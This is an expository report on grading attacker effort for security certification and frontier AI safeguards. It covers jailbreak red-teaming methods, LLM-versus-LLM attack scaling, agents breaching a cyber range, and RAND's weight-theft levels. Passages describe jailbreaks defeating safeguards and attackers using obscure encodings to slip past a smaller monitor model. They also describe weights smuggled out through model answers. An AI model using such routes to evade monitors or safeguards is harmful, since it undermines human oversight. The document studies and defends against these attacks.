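Testers with official access usually don't have to worry about losing it, whereas a developer may suspend a real attacker's account. OpenAI can also restrict an account's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and it makes GPT-6 Astra behave more strictly for accounts it considers higher risk. A laboratory test that leaves out these measures underestimates the work an attacker faces.

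Clymer and colleagues propose measuring account bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the software tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

Bans could make up most of the total effort. In another invented case, a tester finds a jailbreak in seven hours but would have lost 20 accounts to bans. If each replacement takes three hours, the total is 67 hours. Someone who later copies the finished jailbreak may not lose any accounts, because the failed attempts would have triggered the bans. Bans therefore increase the effort of identification more reliably than the effort of exploitation.

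The most important defence against copying is to repair the safeguards quickly. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its filters every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has detected or received. In the test, however, a red-teamer could use one jailbreak to get answers to the whole set of requests within a day. A real novice would benefit from at most about three answers a day and would have to spend the rest of the time on other work. During the test, the developer therefore runs the repair process after every three successful requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first.

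After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and may look on social media and black markets as an attacker would. The developer buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks, so responding within a month was soon enough. But the result depends on those settings, and attackers who were already well prepared when the jailbreak appeared would need less time.

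Anthropic has proposed a four-part draft scale for rating individual cyber jailbreaks, which treats finding a jailbreak and reusing it separately. Two parts describe what the attacker gains: how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, and how many different tasks it works on. The other two describe how easily an attacker can obtain the method and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with higher levels for more serious jailbreaks. Staff may use their judgment to raise the level but not to lower it.

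The same jailbreak's level can change over time. It rises when someone publishes the method, but it may also fall. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that would have let attackers use a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability, in December 2021. No other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the same jailbreak would now rate zero. An old rating repeated without its date could therefore be too high or too low.

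### When the attacker is also a model

Expert hours are expensive, so developers increasingly use models as testers, which also lets them vary the attacker's ability systematically. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first trained 22 models to stop refusing harmful tasks, then had them attack 29 targets with four adaptive methods. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if any try worked.

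As a measure of general ability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Better models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost in a straight line with their scores. Success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe the difference between the two, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score *s* to a logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. For the median target, the success rate *p* follows

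*ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,*

where the gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's.

An attacker as capable as its target has a gap of zero and succeeds on about 31 percent of requests. Against a target that scores 80 percent on MMLU-Pro, the formula predicts a 9 percent success rate for an attacker that scores 62 percent, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study. A newly released open-weight model that matches the target could therefore more than triple the success rate, even though the older target hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model appears.

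The formula also predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as target models improve. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer by a score of 89.8 percent. That person would succeed on about 11 percent of requests against a target that scores 95 percent, and on about 2 percent against one that scores 98 percent. If this is right, human testers will report taking longer to break new models, even if an attacker using a capable model could still break them quickly.

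There are good reasons to doubt the forecast for people. Human attackers reuse tricks across requests, which the four methods did not do. A general knowledge test also measures jailbreaking skill only indirectly. Attackers' success correlated more with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with those in the natural sciences and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. A weak model trained specifically to attack might also do much better than its general score suggests.

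The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a target model's capability and its robustness. It calculated an R² of 0.097 using attacks that people had developed in a public competition, so capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

Differences in the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues used models as attackers and gave every target the same safety instructions, which probably reduced the differences between developers. Some exceptions in their results also support the Institute's explanation. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them from the curve for that relationship. They suggest that Meta's safety training made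 the difference, partly by teaching some of the models to refuse too much.

Making the main model more capable can weaken a system's safeguards. If the main model can interpret an obscure language or code but the smaller model that monitors it can't, an attacker can use it to get past the monitor. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will need less testing. The capability gap between attacker and target seems more useful for predicting how well an existing target will withstand a stronger attacker than for comparing different companies' safeguards.

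### What deeper access buys

Evaluators have weeks to try to defeat a model's safeguards, while attackers as a group may have years. Developers can compensate by giving evaluators advantages that outsiders lack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards to make them easier to defeat. Google DeepMind also wants to keep the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that they don't share blind spots.

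OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute what it calls grey-box access to GPT-5.6. Testers could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. They also saw immediately how the filters classified each attempt. An outsider normally learns only that the system refused and has to guess which layer caused the refusal. With this information, testers can drop a failing approach after one try and focus on the layer that is stopping them.

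Expert testers with grey-box access should need less time to defeat a safeguard than equally skilled outsiders, so their time is a cautious figure for a safety claim. But nobody knows how large the difference is. If the testers need six hours, an outsider might need ten or several hundred. AI evaluators could report two figures, as smartcard evaluators do with special samples, by giving one team full access and another only the public product.

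Deeper access helps testers get more out of the ideas they have, but someone outside may still think of a method that none of them considered. Testers also need access to the version that the developer will release. After the Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration error in the version it supplied prevented the Institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

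## How AI assistance changes attacker grades

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself. Agents can attack chips and company networks as well as other models' safeguards. The attacker grades were designed for human attackers, so evaluators now have to decide how an agent affects each factor in the score. Agents could greatly change two factors, elapsed time and expertise. Secret design knowledge, access to the product and rare equipment are harder for an agent to supply, though it could still help an attacker get any of them.

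### Factor by factor

An AI agent can read documentation, write analysis software and try out ideas day and night, so devising an attack takes less time. The physical part of an attack doesn't speed up in the same way. If someone has to record a chip's power consumption during a million encryptions, the recording takes as long as the chip takes to perform them.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count an agent's hours. The rule for payment terminals divides a machine's unattended running time by three, which makes sense for a computer that tries one key after another. But the rule would count 42 hours of an agent's unattended work as 14 hours, even though the agent may have done what would take a specialist several weeks.

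Expertise is the factor that AI assistance could change most. ENISA recognises two kinds of expert. One can implement a newly published attack from a paper, or devise a new one. The other can operate a complex machine that takes more skill than its manual teaches, such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires chips. An AI agent may supply much of the skill needed to implement or devise attacks. It can also coach someone through operating the machine, but that person still has to do the work by hand.

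An agent doesn't come with a developer's confidential documents, but it may make some of them unnecessary by working out the design from the product itself. For software, O'Donoghue lists as an open question whether evaluators would still need to score knowledge of the product separately if they counted such reverse engineering as part of elapsed time. Under that approach, a faster agent would also reduce the part of the score that comes from knowledge of the product.

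AI assistance changes access least for a physical product, because someone still has to get hold of the cards and open them. If a developer includes the chip's package in the certified product, ENISA allows up to two extra points for identification and four for exploitation when the package is hard to remove. An AI agent can't do the etching, though better instructions might help a beginner destroy fewer chips.

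An agent can't supply an oscilloscope either, but it counts as equipment itself because ENISA's definition covers software and online services. A leading model with its safeguards switched off would probably count as bespoke equipment, because developers give very few people access to one. An attack that uses such a model may therefore lose points for expertise and gain some for equipment. It loses the extra equipment points once someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download.

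### The smartcard example again

The payment-card attack in the earlier example scored 27 points, 7 of them for the three weeks it took to devise and the two days it took to repeat. If an agent cut each phase to under a day, elapsed time would score 1 + 3 = 4, and the total would fall to 24. In the next rows of the table, the attacker also needs less skill.

| Assumption | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Equipment | Total | Card resists |
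|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 27 | Moderate |
| Each phase takes under a day | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| A proficient person can also devise the attack | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 21 | Enhanced-Basic |
| A layman can also repeat it | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 19 | Basic |
| A layman can do both | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 17 | Basic |
| A layman can do both without secret documents | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | No rating |

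The time saving alone drops the card from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic, because 27 is only two points above the bottom of Moderate. A card that scored 28 to 30 would stay in Moderate, and one that scored 31 to 33 would lose the top grade. Replacing the expert with a proficient person takes off another three points but leaves the card in Enhanced-Basic. The card drops to Basic only when a layman can repeat the attack, which requires taking good measurements from a chip, the part an agent helps with least. Enhanced-Basic therefore seems a more realistic result than Basic for now.

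The result in the last row is the most serious because the card gets no rating. That result depends on the assumption that the agent can reconstruct the design within a day. If that took more than four months, identification would score 6 for time and the total would be 16, the minimum for the lowest rating.

The result also depends on who can get the agent. If only a restricted model could do the work in both phases, equipment would count as bespoke and score 11 instead of 7. The total in the fourth row would rise from 19 to 23, which is Enhanced-Basic. ENISA says an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate, so the evaluators might go higher. The four extra points would disappear when an equally capable open-weight model came out. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute has since measured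 smaller gaps. It warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

The points could also disappear if someone jailbreaks the public version of the model, which expert testers have often managed within hours. The payment card's grade would then depend partly on the safeguards of an AI company that has nothing to do with the card.

### The UK's hardest cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or agents can practise attacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has no deliberately planted way in, unlike an earlier range that a model first completed in April. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship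 in July, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The agents started with a network connection and no login, and their only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, resembles the innovation and adaptation that ENISA expects only of experts.

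| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the title are presumably the time of the fastest run. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate on this range is at least 78 percent.

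The attack required little from a person, and it scores low on a rough application of the general Common Criteria scale. It took less than a day (0 points), nobody had to guide the agent (0), the agent had no inside information (0), and access was easy (1). If the unsafeguarded model counts as bespoke equipment, it adds 7. The total of 8 is within the range of a Basic attacker, so a product that fell to such an attack would fail at every level.

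This score applies only to the range as AISI ran it. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI system to respond to an intrusion. AISI turned off one of Windows's defences because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A misconfigured router also let the models pass off their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

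Other limitations make the result an underestimate of what agents can do. AISI points out that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the result.

Zero Energy is also relevant to the knowledge factor. A chip developer keeps its critical design documents on a protected research network, and a smartcard attack gets up to six points if it requires them. If an agent could break into such a network in a day, those points would overstate the difficulty. ENISA requires much stronger protection for critical information, including secure buildings and systems that detect attacks, and Zero Energy had no staff to act on an alarm. Even so, auditors now have good reason to test developers' sites against agents.

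### Real products and longer tasks

The company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware, in cooperation with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

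Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and the older model's results barely depended on the difficulty group. So experts' judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict how hard a challenge will be for an agent, at least below the top group. This is a problem for any scale that gives an attack more points because people find it hard, since an agent might manage an attack rated at 30 points and fail at one rated at 20.

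Irregular also found almost no change in evasion, where both models succeeded about half the time. If agents get better at breaking in than at staying hidden, a network monitored by alert staff will keep more of its protection than a smartcard, which no one monitors.

The UK AI Security Institute also tracks what it calls the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released later, did much better than the faster trend predicted.

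The Institute says its curve is not a forecast, but if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow from one hour to a 40-hour working week in about 25 months. If it doubled every eight months, that growth would take about three and a half years. Both periods are shorter than the five-year life of a certificate, so an evaluator who assumes that an attack will always need a week of expert work could be wrong before the certificate expires.

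The 80 percent standard is also stricter than most attackers need. Someone who succeeds half the time has a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. That reasoning fails when each failure destroys a chip. The Institute measures the horizon on a narrow set of computer tasks, so smartcard evaluators can learn little from it about laboratory measurements.

### What real attackers have gained so far

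The results for agents working alone don't show how much agents help a person. The most direct test of the expertise factor would have beginners attempt the same attack with and without an agent, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. AISI did not measure how much agents help human attackers on Zero Energy. Without such a comparison, an evaluator who changes "expert" to "layman" is relying on judgement.

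Reports suggest that criminals have gained speed more than skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use agent software written for security testing, along with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They work faster and at lower cost, but the NCSC noted that they exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools don't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them.

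These attackers have lost points for elapsed time but few or none for expertise, which matches the second row of the smartcard table better than the lower rows. But this describes autumn 2026 and people who mostly choose badly defended targets. Someone who wants to break a certified chip has a different task, and could be using a better model without the NCSC knowing.

### Keeping or changing the definitions

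ENISA's definitions of a layman and an expert don't mention AI. A certification body can keep them and treat an AI agent as equipment. As agents improve, laymen will be able to do more, attacks will score lower, and products will get lower grades. The payment card in the example would fall from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic or Basic without any change to the card itself.

Suppose a buyer in 2028 is choosing between that card, which was certified in 2025 at Moderate with 27 points, and a new card that has just earned Enhanced-Basic with 23. If evaluators rated the old card again with the agents of 2028, it might score 19. A buyer who relied on the certificates would then choose the weaker card, because its rating dates from a time when attacks took longer.

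Grades could also fall so far that they stop being useful. The card in the example gets only 13 points from knowledge and equipment, three fewer than the minimum for any rating. If agents reduced the time and expertise needed to almost nothing, many cards would be unrated, and buyers could no longer tell which were more secure.

The certification body could instead redefine the levels. A "layman" would be someone with no expertise and an ordinary AI agent, and an "expert" would be a specialist with the best agent available. The body would also have to set new points and bands so that a well-designed card could again reach Moderate. This would keep the grades useful for comparing new products. But a buyer might well think a Moderate card from 2025 was as strong as one from 2028 because they carry the same label, even though only the newer card would have withstood attacks by people with AI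 agents.

Redefining expertise could also make products look stronger than they are. ENISA bases expertise on the attacker's ability to devise and carry out attacks, but doesn't say whether that ability must be the attacker's own. A developer might argue that anyone with a skilled agent is an expert. The attack would then keep all seven of its expertise points, and the card's score would stay at 24 even if a layman with an agent could carry out the whole attack. Buyers would read that breaking the card takes an expert and wouldn't know that the term now includes anyone with a subscription to such an agent.

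Buyers are likely to overestimate the older certificate with either approach. Keeping the definitions is better for comparing certificates, but only if certification bodies repeat the ratings.

They could then put old and new products on one scale, whereas after a redefinition they would also have to convert the old points. But a manufacturer that expects a lower grade has little reason to ask for a re-rating. Whichever definitions apply, a certificate would be easier to interpret if it gave the rating date and the model and budget the evaluators assumed.

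Another option is to leave the grade unchanged and publish a second score for how easily AI can help an attacker. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) divides an attack into four steps: finding a target, preparing the attack, delivering it and carrying it out. Each step scores 0 if suitable AI tools already exist, 1 if an attacker would have to train a model on existing data, 2 if the data doesn't exist but software could generate it, and 3 if software couldn't. The overall score is the lowest of the four.

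Taking the lowest score works poorly for certification. An attacker has to complete every step, so an attack isn't easy just because an agent can find the targets. Yet an attack that starts with an automated search and ends with months in a laboratory would score 0. General-purpose agents have also made the first question less useful, because suitable tools now exist for many software attacks. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs testing against real data, and allow analysts to use a weighted average instead of the lowest score.

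### When evaluators and defenders use the same tools

atsec, a company that runs Common Criteria laboratories, was unworried by AI attackers in the year after ChatGPT appeared. In atsec's *Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation, Validation, Testing and Certification*, it argued that defenders have always adopted attackers' tools, and that developers should use them to find flaws before a product reaches a laboratory.

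Good evidence now supports part of this. The UK AI Security Institute used leading models for two weeks to look for configuration errors in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At the start of November, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws.

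The argument works best for products that developers can still change. If an agent finds a flaw in a chip before it goes on sale, the developer can fix it, and the certificate will be more accurate. Once the chip is in millions of cards, the same discovery helps attackers more, because most cards can't receive an update.

Defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon of the NCSC, as reported by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Laboratories are particularly restricted because they must keep customers' information secret. For example, atsec's policy forbids its staff to put this information into public AI tools, and at the time it knew of no suitable tools that it could run in isolation. Open-weight models have since made that possible, but they are usually weaker than the best hosted ones. An evaluator may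 therefore have a weaker agent than an attacker does, despite having secret documents that the attacker lacks.

Agents could still make evaluations more reliable. An agent might check a calculation that evaluators all assume to be safe, like the one EUCLEAK exploited, because it can easily repeat dull work. But if every laboratory used the same model, they would all miss whatever it missed.

Laboratories must be able to reproduce each other's results, which is harder when an agent may take a different route each time. On Zero Energy, one model needed less than a day and another nearly two days, and that difference alone changes the points for elapsed time on the smartcard scale. A speaker from the German laboratory TÜVIT addressed this requirement in a September 2026 talk on where AI helps laboratories and where it falls short (ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for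 Labs and Vendors)* (2026)).

The talk was part of the annual Common Criteria conference (ICCC) in Rome, and the programme gives an idea of how the field is responding. Italy's cybersecurity agency spoke about rethinking certification for the AI era, and Canada's spoke about monitoring products after they are certified. The chip maker NXP called for a move from "certify before patching" to managing risk over a product's whole life. Other sessions covered running language models locally and using them in the secure environments where chips are designed.

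Most of these proposals would speed up the work around a certificate or monitor products more closely afterwards, which would help certification bodies notice sooner that a grade has become too high. But the points have not changed. An attack that needs expert knowledge still gets five points for identification, whether that knowledge comes from a person or from a $168 AI run.

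## Frontier AI rules that name the attacker to be withstood

Someone who jailbreaks a model gets dangerous help one answer at a time, and the developer may notice and close the account. Stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, lets an attacker remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. Company policies and government rules address both dangers, and many specify the attacker, though they tend to describe thieves more exactly than jailbreakers.

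### RAND's five attackers

Developers and researchers often describe protection against theft using terms from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies.

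| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | one capable person, several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | one capable person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | SL3 |
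| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people from various professions, a year | up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5, so two companies at the same level may be protected very differently.

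RAND defines each class by a fixed combination of people, time and money, instead of adding up points as Common Criteria evaluators do. An attack that needs two people and $5 million of equipment doesn't fit any class neatly. RAND advises readers to pick the closest class and adjust their defences where the real threat differs.

Each level is defined cautiously. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions. The wording for SL5 is weaker still. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives RAND's definition as a system that one could plausibly claim would thwart most top-priority operations. A system that thwarts most operations can still suffer a theft. If it stops 80 percent of the operations in a class and five attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

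AI agents complicate these definitions too. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest cyber range well within the time and budget of an OC1 attacker, though the range lacks the security staff a real AI company would have. RAND's estimates of what an amateur can do date from 2024 at the latest, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

### From an attacker to a checklist

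RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. The methods include guessing passwords, exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees, tampering with suppliers' equipment and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

The experts then scored each method for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score estimates how likely a single operation using that method is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. It also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, whereas Common Criteria assigns no points for motivation.

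An attack method counts as feasible for a class of attacker if it scores above 1, and RAND uses this threshold to decide which defences belong at each security level. For example, if a method scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, a company that wants SL3 can ignore it, but one that wants SL4 needs a defence against it. Eight of the 38 methods are of this kind, probably out of reach for criminals but not for states.

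RAND ends up with a checklist for each level, which it calls a benchmark. Each checklist includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic security training |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory outside reviews, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat programme, attacks by an elite outside team that can see the design and code |
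| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware for every external connection |

The scheme therefore uses all three certificate designs in sequence. The attacker grade determines which attacks matter, and those attacks determine which features a company needs. An inspector would mostly check those features, even though the promise is to withstand a given grade of attacker.

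Nobody has shown that a company with every SL3 measure would stop an OC3 attacker. The scores describe attacks on a company with basic protection, not one that has followed the checklist. They are also rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed more about states, side channels and physical break-ins, so the scores are least certain for the two levels that matter most against governments. The outside attack team at SL3 provides some protection against a checklist that looks complete but doesn't work.

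RAND also warns that repeating an attack can cost far less than developing it, which is a reason to distrust grades stated in money. This is again the difference between identification and exploitation. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that has already paid for it can use it against many targets. If the state uses it in 50 operations, the cost is $10,000 each, which an OC2 attacker could afford.

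RAND calls its checklists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need correcting, but others have started to build on them.

### Protecting weights from the strongest attackers

Later work on SL5 has gone in two directions. In the first, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) refers to US government rules for classified work, such as rules on secure rooms, protected cables, radio shielding and equipment whose emissions leak information. It also cites NIST's general catalogue of security controls and FIPS 140-3. These sources mostly require particular security features. A developer that follows them can draw on decades of government experience, but still has to argue separately that the combined measures would stop an OC5 operation.

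The other approach is to measure the attacker's effort directly. An attacker who controls the servers that run a model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checks that would increase the time such a theft would take from minutes or hours to days or years. The aim is to move from SL3 to SL4 and prepare for SL5.

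Here part of the grade can be calculated. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If an attacker can smuggle out 10 megabytes per second, one terabyte takes

*10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.*

If hardware or checks on the answers reduce the leak to 10 kilobytes per second, the same theft takes just over three years. That is the minimum for anyone who needs the full terabyte and has to use that channel, and a series of failed attacks could not establish such a minimum. It does not apply to someone who walks out with a storage drive, and an attacker who compresses the weights needs less time. Slowing this channel does little to protect the system as a whole unless the developer also closes or slows every other route.

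The calculation works because weights are large, but an employee may be able to pass on the ideas behind a model in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to these ideas. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and defines five more levels, again matched to the five attackers. RAND thinks many developers may already have the measures for the lower levels. A company can use RAND's framework to work out what it would probably need to stop a given attacker, but someone else has to choose the attacker.

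### Which attackers developers choose

Most leading AI developers have published policies on severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Eleven include measures against the theft of model weights, with stronger protection for more dangerous models.

Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's security levels. For a model that could help less well-resourced attackers with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", by which the company means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the quoted wording as vague but praises the company for explaining its choice of level.

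This approach keeps RAND's definition of the attacker but drops its checklist of security measures. Google DeepMind can choose better measures than RAND's, but outsiders lose the easiest way to check whether it has reached the level. The level, SL2, is also modest. It is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, and RAND notes that it doesn't cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 in full and still have a disgruntled employee steal the weights of a model with dangerous weapons knowledge.

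For misuse, the policies describe people in detail, particularly when they discuss weapons:

| Developer | Who the model might help |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | People "with basic technical backgrounds"; at a higher threshold, "moderately resourced state programs" |
| OpenAI | Novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" |
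| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors"; at higher thresholds, well-resourced groups with high skill |
| Microsoft | Someone with a science degree who wants to build a known weapon, or an expert with a doctorate who wants to build a new one |
| G42 | A person "with only introductory biology experience" |

Developers use these attacker descriptions to measure how dangerous a model is. If the model would give such a person significant help, it has crossed a threshold and needs better safeguards. The description does not specify how skilled a jailbreaker those safeguards must withstand, or for how long. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without stating how many hours or dollars of attack they must withstand.

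A biology novice may be very good at jailbreaking, or may copy a jailbreak from someone who is, so "novice" in the threshold doesn't specify how skilled a jailbreaker the safeguards must withstand. A developer could specify this in one more sentence, such as "an expert jailbreaker with no inside information should need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak". The safety case by Clymer and colleagues goes further by stating the attacker's budget and estimating expected harm from the effort needed to get past safeguards.

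### What the law adds, and who checks

Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk, but they don't have to specify an attacker when doing so. According to the text METR quotes, the tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

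For weight theft, the Code requires signatories to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. For misuse, safeguards must hold up under pressure from methods such as jailbreaking, but the Code doesn't specify how much pressure. The company policies similarly have a named attacker for theft and a looser requirement for jailbreaks. But the European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the Code, whereas a company that has only its own policy largely checks itself.

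California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but its framework must explain how it sets them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer violates its own framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

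If a law enforces whatever safety commitments companies write but doesn't tell them how exact to be, it gives them a reason to name weaker attackers or none. A tester who gets through in ten hours can show that a developer broke its promise to "withstand an expert for 100 hours", but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards".

### Levels for safeguards

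*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a way to fill the gap for jailbreaks. GovAI wants developers to report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Developers would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards. Current evaluations mostly examine the model, so GovAI would extend them to access controls and monitoring after release.

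It then sketches how to combine these results into "safeguard levels" that someone could use to judge whether the safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. The benchmarks are a list, the ease of bypass is a measure of effort, and the combined level would be an attacker grade. The proposal is preliminary, and combining the results is the hard part.

Suppose a jailbreak for a public chatbot takes 20 hours to find and replacing banned accounts takes another ten. An attacker has to do both, so that route takes 30 hours. A partner company offers the same model with weaker filters, and a jailbreak there takes three hours. A sensible attacker will take the three-hour route. Effort should therefore be added up along each route, and the level should depend on the easiest route rather than the average of the two, which is 16.5 hours.

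GovAI's recommendations partly reflect this by having developers report on each major version of the service separately. Vetted scientists, for example, might get a version with fewer restrictions but more oversight to compensate. Publishing a single level for the whole model would hide which customers could misuse it more easily.

### Levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves rather than how capable an attacker the system can withstand. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At higher levels, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

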